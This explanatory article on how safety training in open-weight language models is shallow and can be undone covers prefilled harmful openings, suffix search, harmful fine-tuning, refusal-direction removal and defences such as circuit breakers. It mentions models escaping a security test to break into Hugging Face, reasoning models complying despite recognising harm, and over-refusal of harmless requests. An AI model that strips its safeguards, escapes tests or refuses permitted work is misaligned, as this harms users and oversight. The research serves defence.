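# How the depth of safety training affects the risks of releasing open-weight AI models

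## What safety training does and what publishing the weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples include the language models in Meta's Llama series, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training so that it declines requests for help with, say, building a weapon. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add other protections and correct mistakes later. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control, so the safety training has to keep working even when people edit the weights. Whether it does depends on how deep the training is, and researchers have used "deep" in more than one sense.

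### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Researchers write this probability as $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is the user's request, $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an answer that opens with "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" tends to go on to help.

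The weights of a neural network are numbers, often billions of them, that set the strengths of its connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the network as a series of layers that turn the input into more and more abstract representations. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a particular text, so they vary from one request to the next while the weights stay fixed. Someone who has a copy of the model can change either the weights or the activations.

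Developers set a model's weights in stages. In the first and most expensive, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting enormous quantities of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that removing it afterwards is difficult. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, compared with none for the version that Meta had safety-trained.

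Fine-tuning produces that difference. It continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen texts. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies a model answer for each request, and training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the supplied answer. If the requests are harmful and the supplied answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

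Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on LoRA, writes one weight matrix as $\theta = \theta_0 + \theta_B\theta_A$, where $\theta_0$ is the frozen matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_B$ has $r$ columns, $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows and $r = 8$, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The savings don't depend on what the training teaches, so they also apply to removing a model's refusals. After training, the user can permanently add $\theta_B\theta_A$ to the original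 weights, and the model runs as fast as before.

Developers usually combine supervised examples with preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the better of two answers to the same request more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers and receives rewards based on human judgements. Direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs of answers themselves. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources of refusals: the developers first paired human-written refusals with their model's ordinary answers, then tried refusals the model had written under instruction, and kept the model-written ones.

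Refusals learned this way are uneven. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open-weight models on 200 harmful requests in English and on versions of the same requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers to the English originals, but did so for an average of 13.7% of the translated ones. Training can also overshoot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never gave a harmful answer in these tests, and it refused 31.8% of harmless requests with similar wording. (That second figure may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.)

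In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse using supervised examples, examples with written-out reasoning, and preference optimisation. They found that the choice of method also changed how the network computes a refusal. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

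### Who controls a model after release

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and answers requests sent over the internet. The provider can filter requests and answers for harmful content, keep records, check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules. It can also change the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

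With an open-weight model, the user controls all of this. A content filter released with the weights is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. The user can also write the opening words of the model's answer, alter the model's activations while it runs, or train it further, and the developer receives no record of these changes. If the developer publishes a corrected version, it protects only the people who switch to it.

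*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single website. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Taking a model off download sites still helps by slowing its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. Removal stops casual users more than determined ones.

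People without technical skill can also misuse open-weight models. Fine-tuning a very large model takes equipment and expertise that few people have, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a release by what the most capable recipient could do with it. Harm can be unintentional too. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on ordinary business data may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

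Open-weight and hosted models differ in degree. Clever prompts can also get past the safeguards on hosted models, and some providers let customers fine-tune these models through an online service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The provider in that case could still close the account or withdraw the service.

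### The case for openness

Researchers learned much of what they know about safety training from open-weight models. Qi and colleagues could compare base models with their safety-trained versions, token by token, because Meta and Google had published both. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, look for flaws and study a model's inner workings in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Hospitals and firms with confidential data can run the model on their own machines without sending that data to a third party. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt the model for themselves, at a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model from scratch.

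Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which refused much of the work because analysing an exploit looks much like preparing one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Refusals that block attackers will sometimes block victims too, but users who control the model can get around them.

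If a handful of companies own all the capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Brookings warns of this concentration of power, as does Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist interviewed in Hall's *Scientific American* article, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stoica also doubts that limits on American developers would keep capable models from spreading. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, which gives his doubt some support.

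Both these benefits and the potential for harm grow as the models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Whether they do is harder to judge for models near the frontier.

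### What an attacker may want from the weights

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to work out the worst that others could do with it. The resulting study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two goals an attacker may have.

One thing an attacker can do with published weights is restore help that the model could already give. Refusal training taught the model to withhold knowledge it gained in pretraining, so the attacker only has to undo that training. Wallace and colleagues did this to their own model with further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its performance on general science questions held up.

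The other goal is to teach the model dangerous skills that it lacked or had only in part. To do this, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. An attacker might not need harmful material, since skills from legitimate biology or security work can also be used to cause harm.

The two goals differ greatly in cost. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, one group used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. For the harder task, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The comparison is rough because the models and the attackers' aims differ, but the choice of examples is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

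Test scores alone do not show how much of a model's improvement comes from new ability and how much from no longer refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After the malicious training, it scored above human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains from their biology training partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability.

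### Three senses of depth

In this field, "shallow" and "deep" have one established technical meaning, which is how far into an answer safety training has an effect. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal. They call it deep when the model can recover even after starting a harmful answer. Researchers can measure depth by comparing the safety-trained model with its base version at each token, and by that measure the models Qi and colleagues examined had shallow alignment.

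Writers also use "shallow" more loosely, for safety training that is easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, for example, calls the safety behaviour that fine-tuning installs "shallow and cheaply reversible". It is more exact to say that such training lacks tamper resistance, which is the effort it takes to make a safeguard fail while the model stays useful. Tamper resistance is measured in training updates, examples or dollars, unlike the depth described by Qi and colleagues, who count tokens. They do link the two properties, because further training has very little to overwrite when a safeguard is confined to the first few tokens. But a model that recovers well from a harmful opening may still lose that ability when somebody retrains it.

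Depth can also refer to whether the dangerous knowledge is in the model at all. Before pretraining, developers can remove texts on, for instance, how to weaponise viruses. An attacker who then strips out the refusals gets a model that will comply with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. As Tse and colleagues put it, nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although an attacker can still try to teach it or supply the missing documents when using the model. A model's safety could be deep in this sense without any refusal training.

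OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's own anti-refusal training run removed the refusals. Measuring how much knowledge the filter had kept out took a separate experiment.

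## Finding out how many tokens deep the refusals go

To measure how many tokens deep safety training goes, an evaluator gives a model and its base version the same harmful request and the same partly written answer, then compares the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Qi and colleagues made this comparison for Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and other researchers have since adapted it to newer kinds of model.

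### Comparing a model with its base version

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At position $k$ of the answer it is

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where "aligned" means safety-trained and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. It is large if the safety-trained model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely.

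Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has only three tokens: one that starts a refusal, one that carries on with the harmful answer, and one that does neither. At the first position the base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the safety-trained model gives 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Then

$$D_1 = 0.96 \ln\tfrac{0.96}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.60} + 0.02 \ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.30} \approx 2.05.$$

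Now let both models read nineteen tokens of a harmful answer. At the twentieth position the base model gives 0.01, 0.92 and 0.07, and the safety-trained model gives 0.03, 0.90 and 0.07. The divergence is

$$D_{20} = 0.03 \ln\tfrac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.90 \ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.92} + 0.07 \ln\tfrac{0.07}{0.07} \approx 0.013,$$

less than a hundredth of the first value. Safety training has tripled the chance of a refusal at this point, but only from 1% to 3%, so the model will almost always carry on.

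To measure the divergence, Qi and colleagues ran the same harmful answers through both models in each pair. They generated one answer for each of their 330 harmful instructions, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

A high divergence shows that training changed the model at that position, but the change may not have made the model safer there, so an evaluator also has to check what the model writes. Measuring divergence requires the base model. If the developer has published only the safety-trained version, outside evaluators have to rely on tests of behaviour.

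### Why training changes mainly the opening

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the model's safety came from those words alone, Qi and colleagues gave base models the start of a refusal and let them continue. Starting answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Shorter openings worked less well. With "I apologize" alone, the Llama rate fell only to 14.4%.

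The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1. The model then passes ordinary safety tests, but it would still complete the harmful answer if anything got it past the first token.

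The usual training methods do little to correct this. Nobody naturally writes an answer that gives half the instructions for a bomb and then refuses, so supervised fine-tuning lacks such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write next.

The arithmetic of training adds to the effect. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in the supplied refusal by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved that if the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$,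 training can change the later probabilities only at a rate below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. They also measured two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, to around 0.5. At that level, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the bound is simply $C$, which is no reduction. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, though the measured rise is in the direction it assumes.

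Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage can divert an answer well after a refusal has begun, because the model tends to continue whatever it has just written. A safeguard that covers only the opening of an answer doesn't prevent this, and making refusals longer may not either.

### What gets past a shallow refusal

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty. Users of open-weight models can always write the start of an answer, and some hosted services have also allowed it to give customers more control over style.

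Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly. In one, the attacker searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to open with "Sure, here is". In another, the attacker samples many answers under different settings until one happens not to start with a refusal.

Fine-tuning does more lasting damage. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens, where the training answers differed most from its usual refusals.

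Harmless training data had a similar but milder effect. Ten updates on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it to only 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the model had learned to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The summaries had no such opening, so training would have made large corrections at the first tokens and accidentally disrupted the refusals there. This would explain why so much of the damage came in the first ten updates.

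### Training the model to turn back

The first remedy of Qi and colleagues was to show the model what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks in at that point. Training lowers

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k}),$$

so that the model learns to refuse after a bad start. Half the time they set $k$ to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they picked it at random between 1 and 100. They used only 256 harmful requests, along with harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep its general ability.

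After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens. Given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Attacks that search for text to add to the prompt still succeeded on 18.4% of the harmful instructions, about half the earlier rate. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary prompts fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

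Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way against much longer harmful openings. When the opening was 500 tokens long, the model refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary model almost never refused. The training clearly helped, but its protection weakens when openings are much longer than the 100 tokens that the recovery examples covered.

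Further training also makes refusals shallower. Qi and colleagues found that after training on harmless summaries, their deepened model gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of direct requests. Zhang and colleagues instead supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often the model refused to continue. Just 50 updates on harmless instructions cut that rate from 90% to 10%. The two findings are compatible because a model can lose the ability to stop partway through a harmful answer but still refuse at the start. A test that uses only direct requests will miss that loss.

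Recovery training makes it much less useful for someone who holds the weights to supply the first few words of an answer, which is the easiest attack. It protects less against deliberate retraining. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the deepened Llama gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original. An attacker can also train for longer. Recovery training doesn't expose the model to changes in its own weights, which the methods in the next section simulate.

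### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning does its damage mainly at the first few tokens, holding those tokens steady should prevent most of it. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning method to do this. Their version multiplies the usual training push at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

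Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the method limits change. At the start the two models are identical and $w_t$ is 1. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Sure" as the first word from 0.01 to 0.10. The weight is then about 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$, so training almost stops there, but about 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$, so training continues nearly as usual. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

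The table gives the share of harmful answers that Qi and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B-Chat with each remedy.

| Test | Original model | Trained on recovery examples | Original model, first tokens protected during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% | does not apply |
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% | does not apply |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
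| Fine-tuning to act as an obedient agent | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |

The model still learned most of what it was supposed to. It scored 50.1 on summaries, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, though its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%.

A follow-up test supports the diagnosis itself. When Qi and colleagues used the loose setting of 0.1 for every token, fine-tuning on harmful examples produced 86.2% harmful answers. Tightening it for the first five tokens alone brought that down to 4.6%. The strict setting of 2 everywhere was safer still, at 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy collapsed to 2.1%. So the first five tokens do account for most of the damage, at least in this model. (The result also depended on starting the training gently. Without that, the protected model gave 29.1% harmful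 answers.)

This remedy works only where the developer controls the fine-tuning, as with a hosted service that customers use to adapt a model. Anyone who has the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. Honest users of open-weight models could still choose the protected method to avoid weakening the refusals by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

### Refusals that depend on a single direction

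Regardless of how many tokens deep they go, refusals can also be thin in the sense that they depend on a single pattern in the model's activations. At each layer, the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports finding a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The model's other abilities barely changed.

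This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because a person with the weights can make the removal permanent without further training. Token depth may offer little protection, since a model could in principle learn to switch to refusing at any position and still depend on the same direction each time.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models occupies regions of up to five dimensions. Erasing one direction may therefore not remove refusal entirely, though five dimensions is still very few out of thousands. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet pushing the activations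 along any of these directions had much the same effect, producing fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests.

### Whether reasoning models refuse more deeply

The original 2024 measurements came from chat models that start their answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, in which they can assess the request before answering. Researchers have repeated some of the measurements on reasoning models, with mixed results.

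The simplest behavioural test is to supply the start of a harmful answer and see whether the model still refuses. When Zhang and colleagues supplied 25 tokens to several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, in line with the earlier result.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied the thinking of four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations at the first thinking token whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally. Predictions from the word itself were close to chance, so the information was in the activations. They also cut the thinking off at different points and sampled new answers, and found that the outcome rarely changed after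 about the first 20% of the thinking.

Turning on thinking made little difference overall. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority outcome with and without it, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. The text often looked like deliberation, leaning one way and then the other, when the outcome was already almost certain.

The thinking still affects whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then several answers for each chain. Once they fixed the chain, the answers varied much less. They then examined a small set of requests on which different chains led to opposite outcomes. On these requests, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. The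 model refused when the chain began by noting that someone was asking for help with a crime, and complied when it began by trying to work out how the crime might be done. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because they tested different kinds of requests. Ri and colleagues measured large sets of requests, many of which have a predictable outcome, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose cases that could go either way. An early decision is fine when the request is plainly harmful, but it is a flaw if the model's later thinking cannot correct a bad start.

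Some reasoning models fail at the end of their chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to track how likely a model was to refuse over the course of its thinking. In models with weak safety training, the estimate stayed high during the thinking and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. These models apparently recognised that the request was harmful but complied anyway. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no drop.

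The single-direction result holds less well for reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing such a direction increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%, so an attacker who removed refusals this way would end up with a less useful model.

Fewer papers have repeated the token-by-token KL comparison. *SAVeR²* (2026) applied it to a reasoning model trained with a new safety method and found high divergence throughout the thinking and the answer, with little change on ordinary tasks. This shows that deeper training is possible, but not that released models have it, since the model measured was trained with the new method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) averaged over the whole text instead of giving a figure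 for each position. In a small Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, unsafe answers stayed closer to the base model than safe ones did, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from habits the training hadn't removed. *A2D* (2025) adapted the comparison to diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, and found the problem worse there.

Current evidence supports the 2024 diagnosis as a description of behaviour, because models that begin a harmful output, including reasoning models, often continue it to the end. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that safety training in reasoning models affects only the first few tokens. The models tested were also fairly small, so settling the question for the largest open-weight reasoning models would require repeating the KL comparison on them.

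### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues built Any-Depth Alignment on the observation that a model may still detect that its answer is harmful while it continues to write it. Chat models open their turn in a conversation with a special marker, and safety training has taught them to determine at that marker whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of an answer often makes the model refuse to continue.

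The method has two versions. In the first, the software pauses at intervals, inserts the marker in a temporary copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If this text contains a refusal, the software stops the real answer. The second version skips the extra writing and runs a small classifier on the activations at the marker. On the same Gemma-2-9B test with 500 harmful tokens supplied, the first version refused 79% to 94% of the time and the second at least 99.7%. The classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to harmless requests with alarming keywords, and each check took about 25 milliseconds.

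The classifier also kept working after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 on harmful examples. The model mostly stopped refusing, but the classifier still caught about 90% of the harmful answers that the researchers had started for the model. Fine-tuning had not erased the internal signs that the text was harmful.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user who holds the weights can leave these checks out, just like a separate content filter. They recommend the method for operators who control the system. Such operators include companies that offer an open-weight model as a service. The method could be especially useful to a company that has unknowingly weakened the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

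### Putting a safety decision at the start

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) make use of safety's concentration at the start of the answer instead of trying to spread it throughout. They reason that if the first tokens steer everything that follows, the model should use them to make an explicit decision. Their model first describes what the user seems to want, then writes a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. They trained it by reinforcement learning on long conversations in which an attacker hides a harmful request across several harmless-looking messages. In the simplest version, the model earns a reward if its label at the last message matches the known correct label for the conversation and a reply follows.

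On five sets of such conversations, this version raised the average share of safe answers from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. General ability hardly changed, but both models refused more harmless requests. On one test designed to provoke such refusals, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for the Llama model and from 15.6% to 56.8% for the Qwen model. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which understates it, given that both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in this test.

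The KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one given the same instructions was spread over the description of the user's intent, peaked near the label and then faded. The effect of safety training had moved from a stock refusal phrase to the step where the model makes its decision, but the rest of the reply still depended on that step.

With open weights, the user can write that step for the model. When Ma and colleagues forced the label "comply", the trained models still gave safe answers far more often than the untrained ones, so the training had improved the replies as well as the labels. They then forced the label "refuse" and added the beginning of a harmful answer after it. The trained Llama model resisted short additions but weakened as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues designed ShallowDefend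 to protect against attackers who control only their own messages, but a user who runs the model can also delete the instructions that ask for a decision.

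## Training safeguards to resist changes to the model

Recovery examples prepare a model for a bad opening but not for changes to its weights or activations. Researchers have tried to prepare models for such changes by disturbing activations during training, simulating an attacker's fine-tuning, or arranging the weights so that harmful training fails.

The methods below can share one notation. For a request $x$, let $y^-$ be a harmful answer and $y^+$ a refusal. The usual fine-tuning loss is $\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's activations and $\theta_0$ its weights before safeguard training.

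### Perturbing the activations

In latent adversarial training, the simulated attacker alters the model's activations instead of its input text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version in which the attacker aims for a particular harmful answer. Each training step begins with a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes this answer most likely:

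$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, \delta; x, y^-).$$

The loss here is the one the model has after adding $\delta$ to its activations, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The weights then move to make the refusal likely in spite of the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta, \delta^*; x, y^+).$$

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers only at the tokens of the request, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve utility.

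The method trains against perturbed activations because a text attack has to work through the activations. Nobody can train against every possible text, but one perturbation may represent many of them, and it takes much less computation to find. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the full recipe took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2, an earlier method that searches for attack text during training, took more than 6,500 times as much.

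The recipe also perturbed the numbers into which the model first converts each token. It worked well against attacks that don't change the weights. When attackers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, an automatic grader counted 48.8% of attempts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as successful. More refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and adding the perturbations reduced it to 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged by refusal training alone but fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with the perturbations.

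None of this training simulates a change to the weights, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether it gives some protection against one. They tried to make Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that would be useful for developing weapons. Then they retrained the model on the same two examples for up to 20 updates. After ordinary unlearning, this restored an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy. Perturbing the model's activations during unlearning reduced that to 59.9%. All the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

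### Rerouting harmful activations

Circuit breaking targets the harmful answer itself, which a shallow refusal leaves intact. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to replace the activations that normally accompany harmful text with ones the model cannot use. The answer then breaks down even if an attacker gets past the refusal.

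Their main version uses two sets of text. For a harmful text $x_s$, training lowers the similarity between the new activations and the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h_\theta(x_s) \cdot h_{\theta_0}(x_s)}{\|h_\theta(x_s)\| \, \|h_{\theta_0}(x_s)\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. If the original activations were (3, 4), the loss is 1 when the new ones point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as (4, −3) is. The maximum with zero stops training from pushing any further. For a text $x_r$ that the model should handle as before, training keeps the activations where they were:

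$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\|.$$

The total is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$. At the start all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two terms count equally.

A model that already refuses well produces few harmful activations to reroute, because a harmful request alone triggers the refusal. Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the requests and train only on the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the second set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

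They make no assumption about what the attacker writes. They argue that the model has to pass through the same internal states to produce a harmful answer, whatever text or activation change leads to it. The results support this for the attacks they tried. Across ten conditions, including plain requests, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. When the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, Llama's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so the protection extends past the first tokens.

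The method only slightly lowered Llama's benchmark scores. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average over a set of standard benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Training changes only a LoRA addition to the weights, and the finished model needs no extra computation to run. But Zou and colleagues designed the method to resist attacks on the input and the activations. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can change the weights that do the rerouting.

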